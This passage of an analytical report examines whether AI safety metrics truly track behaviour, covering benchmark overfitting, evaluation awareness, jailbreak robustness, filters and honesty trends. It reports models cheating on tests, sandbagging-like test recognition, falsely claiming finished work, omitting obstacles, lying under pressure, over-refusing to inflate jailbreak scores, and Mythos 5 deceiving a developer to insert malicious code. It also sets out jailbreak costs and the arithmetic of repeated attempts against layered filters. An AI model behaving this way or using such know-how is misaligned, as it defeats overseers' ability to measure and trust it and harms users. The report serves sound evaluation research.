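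The predictions were also unreliable when new kinds of model appeared. In mathematics and science, they did no better than the simple average in four of ten test periods, and judges from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025. Using transcripts to measure alignment would add another problem, since a model may behave well just because it recognises a test.

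## Can a score improve while the behaviour it stands for does not?

A benchmark's error rate can fall without any improvement in the behaviour it is meant to measure, even when its items are sound, its judge is accurate and scores are well below the maximum. The developer may have trained the model for that kind of test, the model may have more knowledge than its predecessor, or it may have recognised the test.

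### Training on what the tests measure

Developers use benchmarks to decide which training methods to keep, so they may keep a method because it suits the benchmark. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner measured how far benchmark gains carry over to other tests. They worked in Anthropic's fellowship programme and used AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 as the researchers.

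Teams of five agents each worked on one of ten alignment failures, such as deception, power seeking, jailbreaks and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). For each failure, the team tried to improve a small open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters. An agent read the literature, wrote a training program, trained the model for about half an hour and received its scores on three to five benchmarks. It then tried again, for up to 48 hours. The score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

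c = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

A rise from 60% to 70% closes a quarter of the gap to 100%, so c = 0.25. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of c over all the benchmarks, which favours balanced gains. A method that closes 64% of the gap on one benchmark and 4% on another scores 16%, although the ordinary average is 34%. If any benchmark fails to improve, the score is zero.

The agents had the names of these benchmarks but not the test items. For each failure, the researchers also held back another benchmark, about which the agents had no information. The top-scoring method beat the untrained model on all ten held-back benchmarks. The gains also carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. In Petri audits with new scenarios, the trained models behaved better for almost every failure.

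When the agents had only one benchmark to improve, by contrast, their gains barely carried over to other measures. A team working on prompt injection (instructions hidden in the material a model reads) closed 70.9% of the gap on its own benchmark. On two others, its method closed 2.0% of the gap and widened it by 11.9%. Three more teams each optimised against a different jailbreak benchmark. All three improved on their own benchmark, but their average change on the other measures was within 0.03 of zero.

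Refusing more often was one easy way to raise a jailbreak score. On HarmBench, the methods that Chen and colleagues rejected for refusing too many harmless requests closed 80.1% of the gap, compared with 28.6% for the methods they accepted. The same thing happened in a week-long run aimed at reducing ten failures at once in a model with 32 billion parameters. The best acceptable method scored 21.6 out of 100, while a method that failed the check on harmless requests scored 48.0. No acceptable method beat 21.6 in the last 15 hours, although the rejected method shows that the audit scores could still rise.

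A higher benchmark score did not always bring a better audit result either. On Petri's scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the worst, the untrained model scored 7.5 for deception. A method from the middle of the agents' ranking lowered this to 5.4 and the top method lowered it to 5.7, a difference within the margin of error. For prompt injection, the middle method improved the score by 6.2 points and the top method by 6.6. Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for each of these two failures, too few to tell whether the audit gains had stopped or only slowed.

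The held-out results are good evidence that optimising against several varied benchmarks can change behaviour beyond those benchmarks. But some held-out tests were closely related to the ones the agents had optimised. For power seeking, they were unseen games from the same collection. The audits were more independent, although Claude Sonnet 4.6 both conducted and judged them. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the gains survive extensive further training. The agents also need a benchmark to work with, so a failure that nobody has learned to measure would remain. The deception score improved to 5.7 out of 10, which is still far from good behaviour.

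The check on general ability was also loose. Scores for following precise instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, but the method still passed because the test was too small for such drops to count as significant.

The study compared the agents with 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year. These people proposed 30 training methods for seven of the failures and had up to eight hours for each. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Giving the agents a human idea to start from made no clear difference.

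Chen and colleagues do not regard this as a direct contest, because the people could not test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 scored methods, some of which will have been lucky. If 150 methods each had a true score of 50%, the highest score on a 200-item test would typically be about 59%. The study found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those an agent had rerun the same model, hoping to get a higher score by chance. A held-out test gives a fresh measurement, which removes most of this luck.

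In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% for alignment in Petri audits, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. The audit was both the target of the training and the measure of its success, so the result is weaker evidence of a general improvement.

### Scores that follow general ability

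A model can also improve on a safety benchmark because it has become more capable. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) titled their study *Safetywashing*, their name for presenting such gains as safety progress. They took dozens of language models' scores on common tests of knowledge and reasoning, and used the weighted sum that best separated the models (the first principal component) as each model's capability score. This sum accounted for about three quarters of the variation in the test scores. They then calculated the rank correlation between the models' capability scores and their scores on each safety benchmark.

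Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions, had a correlation of about 0.8 with capability, so a developer could have raised them just by training a larger model. Resistance to jailbreaks was not as strongly linked to capability. These figures cover models from 2024 and earlier, so they are not a guide to current benchmarks.

Later work shows that the link between general ability and safety scores depends on what a benchmark measures. On the MASK test, models trained with more computation tended to be less honest. The item response study of eight safety benchmarks found at least two separate traits, so a single scale of general ability cannot account for all safety scores.

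Chen and colleagues test this more directly by comparing a model with itself before and after safety training. Safety scores rose while general knowledge stayed level or improved slightly in eight of the ten cases, and instruction following got worse. Greater ability is therefore unlikely to explain the higher safety scores.

Capability and alignment are harder to separate among commercial models. Anthropic found Claude Sonnet 5 less aligned than its more capable recent models. But alignment does not always improve with capability, since Anthropic also reports that Claude Mythos 5 behaved slightly worse than the earlier Mythos Preview.

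An improvement that correlates with capability can still be real. If a model repeats fewer falsehoods because it knows more, its users benefit, but this does not show that the model has become more willing to tell the truth. Comparing each model with others of similar capability can help separate the two effects. If those models have an average error rate of 12% and this one has 8%, the difference of four percentage points needs an explanation other than capability, and safety training is one possible explanation.

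### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes tests that examined it in a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96% of runs, the model considered that it might be in an evaluation, according to a Chinese news article about the work, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

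A model can consider that it may be in a test and still behave as it would have anyway. Anthropic uses a stricter measure, in which an investigator examines the model's internal activity and a judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that recognition of the test is linked to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 32% for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 36% for Opus 5.5, as cheema reports.

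For the earlier Mythos Preview, Anthropic counted any transcript in which the model privately considered whether it was being tested, which came to about 29%. This was most common in scenarios about resisting shutdown and working with high autonomy, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. A misleading result would matter most in those scenarios. The 29%, 43% and 96% figures measure different things, so they do not form a trend.

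None of these percentages shows how much a model's behaviour changes. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment that does. In an environment designed to tempt models into cheating, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate dropped to 7%. For Fable 5.1, the rates were 57% without the line and 53% with it. The newer model therefore looks 1.7 times better without the line and 7.6 times better with it.

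On a wider set of such traps, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time on average, a third as often as the next best model, Opus 5.5. But it still cheated on an ordinary programming task with exploitable flaws, and peralice judged that it lied, overclaimed and took advantage of weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 did. These results are tentative and come from a few days' work, and the 34% may be too low if the model already suspected a trap.

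The main evidence that behaviour has improved along with scores comes from Leike's *Alignment is not solved*. While developing Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, Anthropic found that one training dataset was causing much of the model's evaluation awareness, and removed it. The final model was much less aware of tests and much less misaligned. If earlier good scores had depended mainly on recognising tests, misbehaviour should have become more visible. Leike's best guess is that evaluation awareness has some effect, but a minor one compared with Anthropic's progress. He adds that static tests and users' impressions also suggest that alignment has improved.

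That argument is sound for Opus 4.5, although other changes during its training could have hidden a harmful effect of lower test awareness. It is weaker evidence about newer models. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signs of test recognition in Mythos Preview, some alignment scores got worse, which suggests that recognising the tests had been improving those scores. Leike does not extend his conclusion to other companies' models.

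During an AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into real software by deceiving its developer. AISI and Anthropic both later found that newer models behaved better in similar tests. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the two organisations disagree about whether the newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised that they were being tested.

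A model can also behave worse when it suspects a test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the incident in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated people, but gave invalid reasons. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The paper therefore recommends treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

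### Detected and actual misalignment

Suppose a model misbehaves at rate m in actual use, and a test of the same behaviour reports rate r. The ratio

D = r / m

shows how much of the actual misbehaviour the test reveals. D is 0.8 if the test reports 8% and the actual rate is 10%. It can exceed 1 if a model takes more risks in a test because it believes that nothing is real.

If D stays constant, the trend keeps its shape. Every measured rate is wrong by the same factor, so the whole curve moves up or down on a logarithmic chart. A ratio that shrinks as models become more capable is more misleading. If the actual rate falls as K^(−b), where K is capability, and D falls as K^(−g), then

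r = constant × K^(−(b + g))

The measured rate still falls in a straight line on logarithmic axes, but more steeply than the actual rate. With b = 0.2 and g = 0.3, each tenfold rise in capability divides the measured rate by 3.2 but the actual rate by only 1.6. It is impossible to tell from the measured curve alone how much of its slope comes from a fall in the actual rate.

A shrinking D can also hide a floor. In this invented example, the actual error rate is levelling off at 4%.

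| Model generation | Actual rate | Measured rate if D stays at 0.8 | Measured rate if D starts at 0.8 and falls by 40% each generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 8.0% | 8.0% |
| 2 | 7.0% | 5.6% | 3.4% |
| 3 | 5.5% | 4.4% | 1.6% |
| 4 | 4.8% | 3.8% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 4.4% | 3.5% | 0.5% |

If the required level is 1%, the fourth model appears to meet it in the last column, but in actual use it misbehaves at almost five times that rate.

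D might shrink for several reasons. Apollo Research (2026) expects more capable models to be better at concealing that they recognise a test, which would make the problem harder to detect as it grew. The Fable experiment gives a rough idea of D's possible size. If the rate without the added line is the actual one, D would be 0.93 for Fable 5.1 and 0.21 for Fable 5.2 in a test openly identified as one. Real audits are less obvious, so their D should be closer to 1.

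Ordinary debugging can have the same effect even if models never recognise a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of cases and the developer's tests detect four fifths of these failures. Training removes nine tenths of the detectable failures and none of the others. The measured rate falls from 8% to 0.8%, but the actual rate falls only from 10% to 2.8%, and D drops from 0.8 to 0.29. This is less of a concern if training against detectable failures also removes undetectable ones, as the held-out results of Chen and colleagues suggest it sometimes does.

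### Checking a falling score

A new, private test can show whether a model has been trained too closely to an old test. Testers should write the new test after the model's training has ended and run it on the previous model too. If the newer model's advantage is much smaller on the new test than on the old one, part of the apparent progress came from fitting the old test. Keeping the test private does not prevent evaluation awareness, because a model may still recognise from the artificial setting that it is being tested.

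To make it harder for models to recognise a test, AISI has built a tool on top of Petri that simulates realistic working environments. Models could barely distinguish its transcripts from real use of a coding agent, and they judged it less test-like than standard Petri in 74% of comparisons, according to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of April 2026* (2026). Any remaining awareness of being tested should then come mostly from the task, which can look suspicious even in a realistic setting.

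Comparing scores with behaviour in actual use is the most direct check, because it estimates m itself. OpenAI did this in its study of simulated deployment. But developers have to find the failures in their records, and they will miss some. For this reason, AISI treats the cheating rates its monitor detects as lower bounds.

A count of incidents can be too low because some records were not searched. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 test transcripts and identified three cases in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this scan missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth case. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts from tests, training and other logs, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant. It found no further cases as serious. The wider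 search makes it less likely that many incidents were missed, but it did not measure how often Claude would overlook one.

Models can recognise a test without mentioning it, as Anthropic reports for Mythos 5, but internal measurements can detect this recognition. Testers can then suppress its internal signs and see whether behaviour changes, although they may miss signs that their instruments cannot detect. They can also run the same scenario with and without an explicit statement that it is a test. If developers published both error rates for every model generation, a widening difference would suggest that the measured trend was becoming less reliable.

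Developers can also avoid training models to recognise tests. In their runs on larger models, Chen and colleagues rejected any training method that significantly increased evaluation awareness, even if it improved the alignment score.

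## Are AI models still becoming harder to jailbreak?

Newer AI models resist known jailbreaks much better than older ones, but testers still find new jailbreaks that work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company tried old cybersecurity jailbreaks on the model and its safeguards before releasing it in September. None produced a successful attack in a test based on known browser flaws. OpenAI then searched for new techniques and found more jailbreaks that got the system to help develop attacks. It has added countermeasures and is still testing them.

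Most alignment tests, such as questions that tempt a model to lie, stay the same when a model improves. But jailbreakers who fail try something else, so they keep finding new weaknesses as developers fix the old ones. The success rate on a fixed list of attacks can therefore fall to zero while a determined attacker still gets through.

### Old attacks and new attackers

OpenAI's fixed list of jailbreaks shows how large the improvement can look. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded against each model without its usual external filters. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna are cheaper models that OpenAI released later in September.

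| Type of request | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 88.5 | 94.2 | 2.7 | 14.2 | 26.2 |
| Violence, severe | 62.0 | 51.7 | 1.7 | 9.5 | 10.7 |
| Cybersecurity | 43.0 | 41.0 | 8.5 | 20.2 | 12.5 |

The fall from 94.2% to 2.7% overstates the progress. Automated attackers had written these prompts to jailbreak earlier GPT models, so those models were bound to do badly. A fair comparison would need attacks written against Astra with the same effort.

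Two other results suggest that much of the gain is real. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to train Astra. In a separate test, Astra also did better than its predecessors against unfamiliar attackers that could read its answers and adapt over several turns. The later models resisted most of these attacks less well than Astra, so the newest model is not always the hardest to jailbreak. OpenAI adds that some of Luna's higher scores may come from refusing more requests in general.

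GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, did well against a fixed set of attacks but badly against people who could adapt. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, combined mostly public jailbreaks into about 1,500 attacks and ran them against four leading models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5 at an estimated cost below $14,000, but many for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at less than $300 each. The leaderboard's automated evaluators miss about a quarter of successful attacks, which is too few to explain the gap between the models.

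FAR.AI did not test attackers who adjust their approach after a refusal, so its chief executive, Adam Gleave, in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, calls the test a minimum standard. AISI's experts could adapt, and they found universal cybersecurity jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before its launch, some within hours. Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk* reports that these jailbreaks seemed to leave the model's hacking ability intact. OpenAI says it fixed the specific jailbreaks AISI reported, so FAR.AI may have tested a better-defended version than AISI did.

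### How long an expert needs

AISI also measures how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. This measure has advantages over the attack success rate, because it includes the attacker's ability to adapt and can keep rising after every old attack has failed, but it is much less precise. A success rate can come from thousands of trials, whereas a search time usually comes from one small team attacking one system once.

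AISI's most recent published jailbreak time is about six hours, which is how long its red team took to get hacking tips from the newest version of ChatGPT, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (May 2026). Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cybersecurity query OpenAI had supplied.

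The best-known comparison is older, from AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. Experts tried to get help with biological misuse from two leading systems released six months apart. They needed 10 minutes to jailbreak the earlier system and more than seven hours for the later one, about 40 times as long. AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. The answers it extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

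Two measurements cannot show the shape of a trend, although the British government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes "huge strides". If the time needed to break a system keeps multiplying by 42 every six months, a system released a year after the later of the two would take about 12,000 hours. If the time grows by the same number of hours every six months, that system would take about 21. The six hours for ChatGPT fits neither forecast, but it is not evidence of levelling off either, because it concerned hacking, and AISI usually finds systems much better defended against biological misuse.

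Part of the fortyfold difference may also come from one known weakness. The tester in the 10-minute case found and applied a vulnerability that was already public, while the testers in the seven-hour case had to invent a new jailbreak. If the later system had also had a public vulnerability, it might have been jailbroken in minutes too.

The time needed to jailbreak a model also depends on the attacker's skill and tools. AISI expects a novice to take far longer than its experts. In February 2026, however, AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Such tools can reduce the human time an attack takes even if the safeguards have not weakened. A successful jailbreak is also not a direct measure of harm. AISI warns in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that a jailbroken model's answers may be inaccurate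 or of no use to a novice.

### Effort matters more than capability

The time it takes to jailbreak a model varies greatly, even among models of the same age. The talk *State of Jailbreaks* gives rough figures of 30 minutes for one company's latest model and five hours for another's. AISI found that basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on some recent systems. It attributes the differences mostly to how much companies invest in defences and which models they choose to protect with their best defences.

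Companies also protect some subjects much more than others. For example, an extra monitoring model may cover only biology, so the main model's training is the only protection against other malicious requests. Biological misuse may also be easier to block because fewer people have harmless reasons to ask about it. AISI found gaps even within single categories, where a system answered some malicious requests without any jailbreak.

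Models with open weights, which anyone can download and run, are the hardest to protect. Users can switch off any filters and cheaply remove the training that makes a model refuse. The developer cannot repair copies people have already downloaded. Early research suggests that leaving harmful material out of the training data may help, though AISI says it is unclear how precise or effective this is.

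More capable models are not reliably more robust to attack. AISI compared models' scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, with the average success rate of attacks from a public competition. In a linear fit, GPQA scores explained only about 10% of the variation in attack success (R² = 0.097). The comparison does not show how robustness would change if a developer made a model more capable and kept its safety work the same. AISI notes that such a model could become easier to attack if a weaker monitoring model no longer understood its conversations.

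This makes safety effort a better basis than capability for forecasting jailbreak resistance. Jailbreak success rates could fall steeply for the best-defended companies, subjects and models while barely changing across the whole industry.

Some of that effort is now automated. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) looking for universal jailbreaks before it released GPT-5.6. For Astra, it reports 200,000 GPU-hours for one measured part of the search. The smaller number does not mean that OpenAI searched less, because it leaves out the rest of the search and the company's automated attackers had become more efficient.

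### Filters around the model

Much of the recent progress has come from classifiers, separate programs that check conversations for dangerous content. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which monitor conversations in real time, are among the additional safeguards that AISI credits for progress on biological misuse. OpenAI similarly uses a fast classifier to check whether a conversation concerns biology or cybersecurity, and a slower reasoning model to examine the ones it flags. Other classifiers look for warning signs in the main model's internal activity and can pause an answer before the user sees it.

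Checking conversations in two stages saves computing power. If the fast classifier costs c₁ per conversation, the reasoning model costs c₂, and the fast classifier passes on a share q, the average cost is

c₁ + q·c₂

Suppose, for illustration, that the fast classifier costs 1% as much as the main model's answer and the reasoning model costs 50% as much. If the fast classifier flags 2% of conversations and the reasoning model examines only those, the filters add 2% to the total cost, compared with 50% if the reasoning model examined everything. However, a dangerous answer gets through if either stage misses it. If the fast classifier catches 95% of dangerous answers and the reasoning model recognises 90% of those, together they block 85.5%.

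A filter adds the most protection when it fails on different attacks from the main model. If 5% of attacks get past the model's refusals, 5% get past the filter, and the failures are independent, then 0.25% get past both. If the same attacks beat both, the figure stays at 5%. OpenAI trains the biology safeguards in its models separately from its classifiers to make shared failures less likely. However, an adaptive attacker will look for attacks that beat both.

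SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, tested OpenAI's protected systems. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to refuse 33.8% of the requests it should have refused, and Astra failed to refuse 17.1%. Over the same period, the share of harmless requests the system refused rose from 1% to 4.7%.

A stricter cut-off could explain all of that change. A standard calculation from signal detection theory treats harmful and harmless requests as two bell curves on a scale of apparent danger. The curves are 2.7 standard deviations apart for GPT-5.6 Sol and 2.6 for Astra, so by this measure Astra's safeguards are no better at telling the two kinds of request apart. OpenAI's own biology tests, which leave out the filters, are more encouraging. Unsafe answers to the most severe requests fell from 5.7% to 0.2%, while false refusals rose only from 1.1% to 2.2%.

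The improvements have come from different layers of defence. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the company mainly strengthened the filters for GPT-5.6 and put more of its effort into the model itself for Astra. In OpenAI's tests, the reasoning monitor used with Astra performed about as well as the one for GPT-5.5. A company can therefore keep reducing the overall success rate of jailbreaks after one layer has stopped improving, as long as it can improve another.

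### What repeated attempts do

If an attack has a fixed chance p of success and each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each jailbreak attempt independently succeeds with probability p, an attacker has an even chance of at least one success after about 0.69/p attempts. This is 69 attempts if p is 1%, and 693 if p is 0.1%. Cutting the success rate tenfold therefore means the attacker needs about ten times as many attempts, which may take little effort if a computer sends the requests.

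Real requests vary in difficulty, which affects extrapolation from a few attempts to many. The security company Gray Swan tested Astra with prompt injection, which follows the same arithmetic as jailbreaking. Averaged over all scenarios, the estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every scenario were equally vulnerable, Astra's figure would rise to 45% after 100 attempts. If Astra always failed within 15 attempts in 8.5% of scenarios and never failed in the rest, the figure would stay at 8.5%. The true figure should lie between the two, assuming that attempts are independent and each scenario has a fixed chance of failure.

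For a test with n prompts, each with its own chance of success pᵢ, the expected share that remains unbroken after k attempts is

S(k) = (1/n) · Σ (1 − pᵢ)^k

Each term in this sum falls exponentially, but the average can fall much more slowly because the easy prompts tend to succeed early, so those that remain are mostly hard. In an invented test with 1,000 prompts, the chance of success per attempt is 10% for 900 prompts, 1% for 90, 0.1% for nine and 0.01% for one. The table compares this test with one where every prompt has the same 9.1% chance, which is the average for the mixed test.

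| Attempts per prompt | Expected unbroken prompts, mixed difficulty | Expected unbroken prompts, equal difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 909 | 909 |
| 10 | 405 | 386 |
| 100 | 42 | 0.07 |
| 1,000 | 4.2 | practically 0 |
| 10,000 | 0.37 | practically 0 |
| 100,000 | 0.00005 | practically 0 |

Between 10 and 10,000 attempts, each tenfold increase in attempts divides the number of unbroken prompts in the mixed test by roughly ten. This looks like a power law, although each individual prompt follows an exponential. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, calls this effect of averaging well established and cites Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), among others. After 10,000 attempts, the number of unbroken prompts drops sharply because the test contains no harder prompts. A larger test with a few even harder prompts would have followed the power law for longer.

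In experiments with repeated sampling, Biroli found that no fixed power law held and that an apparent switch to an exponential could be explained by the limited number of prompts. Developers should therefore be careful about using a curve from a few hundred attempts to predict results after a million. They should also report which prompts have not yet produced a jailbreak, since these may or may not be the most dangerous ones.

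### When a higher cost is enough

Developers do not expect the success rate to reach zero. OpenAI considers it likely that some universal jailbreaks will exist for any model based on deep learning, the technology behind current AI. It aims to make finding one take considerable time and effort. A cost of $14,000 might deter a lone amateur but is small for a state or a criminal group. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports that Russian cybercriminals have already used jailbreaks.

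Attackers can also share jailbreaks. If an expert spends seven hours on a universal jailbreak and 1,000 people use it, that is about 25 seconds of work per person. The protection those seven hours provide then depends on how fast the developer notices and blocks the jailbreak.

Suppose attackers need T days to find a new jailbreak after each repair, and the developer needs d days to block it. The system is then open to attack for a share of the time equal to

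d / (T + d)

If finding a jailbreak takes 30 days and blocking it takes three, the share is about 9%. The developer could reduce it to 1% by making jailbreaks take about ten times as long to find (297 days) or by blocking each one within about seven hours. A defence that never stops all attacks can therefore become good enough for some uses. The calculation fails if attackers keep a jailbreak secret and the developer doesn't notice its use.

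AISI argues that strong safeguards are valuable even if they only delay misuse. They create what it calls an "adaptation buffer", the time after defenders learn of a dangerous capability and before malicious people can easily use it. During that time, security teams can use the same capability to repair software, and governments can prepare. The buffer ends once attackers can get a sufficiently capable model without effective safeguards. In its report, AISI put leading closed models four to eight months ahead of open ones. If an open model gains a dangerous ability six months after a closed one, even perfect safeguards on the closed model delay misuse of that ability by only about six months.

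## Are dishonesty and mistaken refusals falling toward zero?

Unlike jailbreaks, false statements and needless refusals affect ordinary users without any attacker involved. Both have become rarer in some recent models, but the decline has not been steady, and one form of dishonesty can increase while another decreases in the same model.

### Not knowing and lying

A model can state a falsehood because it doesn't know the truth, or it can state something that it represents internally as false. Adam Kalai and three colleagues give an example of ignorance in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. In the MASK example of the communications officer, by contrast, the model is lying.

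Testers measure ignorance by asking short factual questions with one correct answer and counting right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. OpenAI released the best-known set, SimpleQA, in late 2024. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) is a cleaned-up version with 1,000 questions, which models must answer without a web search or other tools. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better on it than GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, which both came out later, so a newer model does not always know more. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes a similar test, with questions that interest many users and have answers in Wikipedia. This test contains only questions that models found difficult, so its error rates cannot extend a trend line from SimpleQA.

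The MASK benchmark measures whether models lie under pressure. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists its six kinds of pressure, including requests to invent statistics, continue a draft that contains falsehoods, and stand by an earlier false statement. In another kind, the instructions give the model facts and encourage it to tell the user something else, so testers know what the model has been told is true. Ren and colleagues found that most leading models of the time scored well on tests of truthfulness but often lied under such pressure.

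OpenAI also tests whether models report honestly on their own work. Its "coding deception" test looks for false claims in a model's final message, such as a claim to have checked code that it never ran. Another test gives the model a task that needs a web search, disables the search tool and records whether the model admits that it could not search.

### Honesty measures that move in different directions

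The table compares models only where the developer ran the same test on both.

| Error | Models compared | Change in the newer model |
|---|---|---|
| False claims about coding work | GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra | Fell to about a quarter |
| Not admitting that search was unavailable | GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra | Fell to about a tenth |
| Factual errors in conversations that users had flagged | GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra | Fell substantially |
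| False claims of having completed a task | Earlier Claude models, Claude Mythos 5.1 | Fell |
| Wrong answers to factual questions without tools | Claude Mythos 5, Claude Mythos 5.1 | Rose, as did right answers |
| Asserting known falsehoods when instructed to | Recent Claude models, Claude Mythos 5.1 | Rose |
| Not mentioning obstacles to the work | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | Rose in two tests |

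The top two rows come from OpenAI, which measured both models at their highest reasoning effort and without the standard instructions its products use to discourage deception. The tasks were chosen to elicit dishonesty, so the rates do not apply to normal use. A ratio also doesn't show how close the error rate is to zero, since a fourfold fall could be from 40% to 10% or from 0.4% to 0.1%.

The test of factual errors favours newer models because it uses conversations in which users had caught earlier models making mistakes. Suppose two models each get 10% of all questions wrong, but on unrelated questions. On a test made up of the old model's mistakes, the old model could fail every time and the new one only 10% of the time, although they are equally reliable overall. The real bias is probably smaller, because models tend to get the same questions wrong. Outsiders also have trouble judging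 OpenAI's factual results. Fortune (2026) quotes two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, complaining that the Astra system card gives "barely any details" about an internal hallucination benchmark, not even the number of items. Without that number, readers cannot calculate the margin of error.

Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.1 less honest under pressure than its recent predecessors. It more often followed instructions to say something it knew was false when it judged the claim to be fairly harmless. In automated audits, however, it was less likely than previous models to claim falsely that it had finished a task or to make up inputs it had not received. A single honesty score combining these measures could rise, stay flat or fall, depending on how they were weighted.

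OpenAI had a similar result in November 2026. Its *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the two new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, though, they were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions, so the models are evidently able to mention obstacles.

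In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) sees even the unchanged scores as bad news. He expects tests to become more misleading and the challenge to grow as models improve, so he thinks a model that only matches its predecessor's scores is losing ground. His argument concerns the required level and the reliability of the tests, and the omissions are a setback even for someone who rejects it.

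These results do not yet form a consistent downward trend in lying under pressure that could be extrapolated. OpenAI's September card for Astra has a coding deception test, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), published in October, replaces it with a test called "blocker deception". OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) also uses the new name. The fourfold fall in September and the November result therefore should not be treated as one series to judge whether the rate is levelling off.

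### Why a calibrated model makes things up

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Santosh Vempala, 2023) gives a mathematical argument that the rate of errors of ignorance has a floor in base models, which have learned to predict text but have had no further training. The later paper by Kalai and colleagues extends the argument to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know". It also derives the result from the simpler task of telling valid statements from errors.

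A language model can be given a quiz in which half the statements are valid ones from the training distribution and half are plausible errors picked at random. The model accepts every statement to which it gives a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors.

Suppose the model wrongly accepts a share a of the |E| errors. It then gives each of those a·|E| false statements a probability above 1/|E|, so when it writes freely, it will produce one of them with a probability of at least a.

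Suppose it also wrongly rejects a share b of the valid half. If the model is calibrated, it gives the rejected statements as much total probability as they have in real text, which is b. Few of these can be valid, because there are only |V| valid statements and each rejected one has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest of the probability falls on errors. Adding the two parts gives

error rate ≥ a + b − |V|/|E| − δ

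where δ is the amount by which the model departs from calibration. Since each half of the quiz counts equally, a + b is twice the share of the quiz that the model gets wrong. If it misjudges 10% of the statements, at least about 20% of what it writes will be false, minus the two corrections.

Ordinary pretraining keeps δ small because it reduces prediction loss. If a model gave the accepted statements too much or too little total probability, rescaling that probability would lower the loss.

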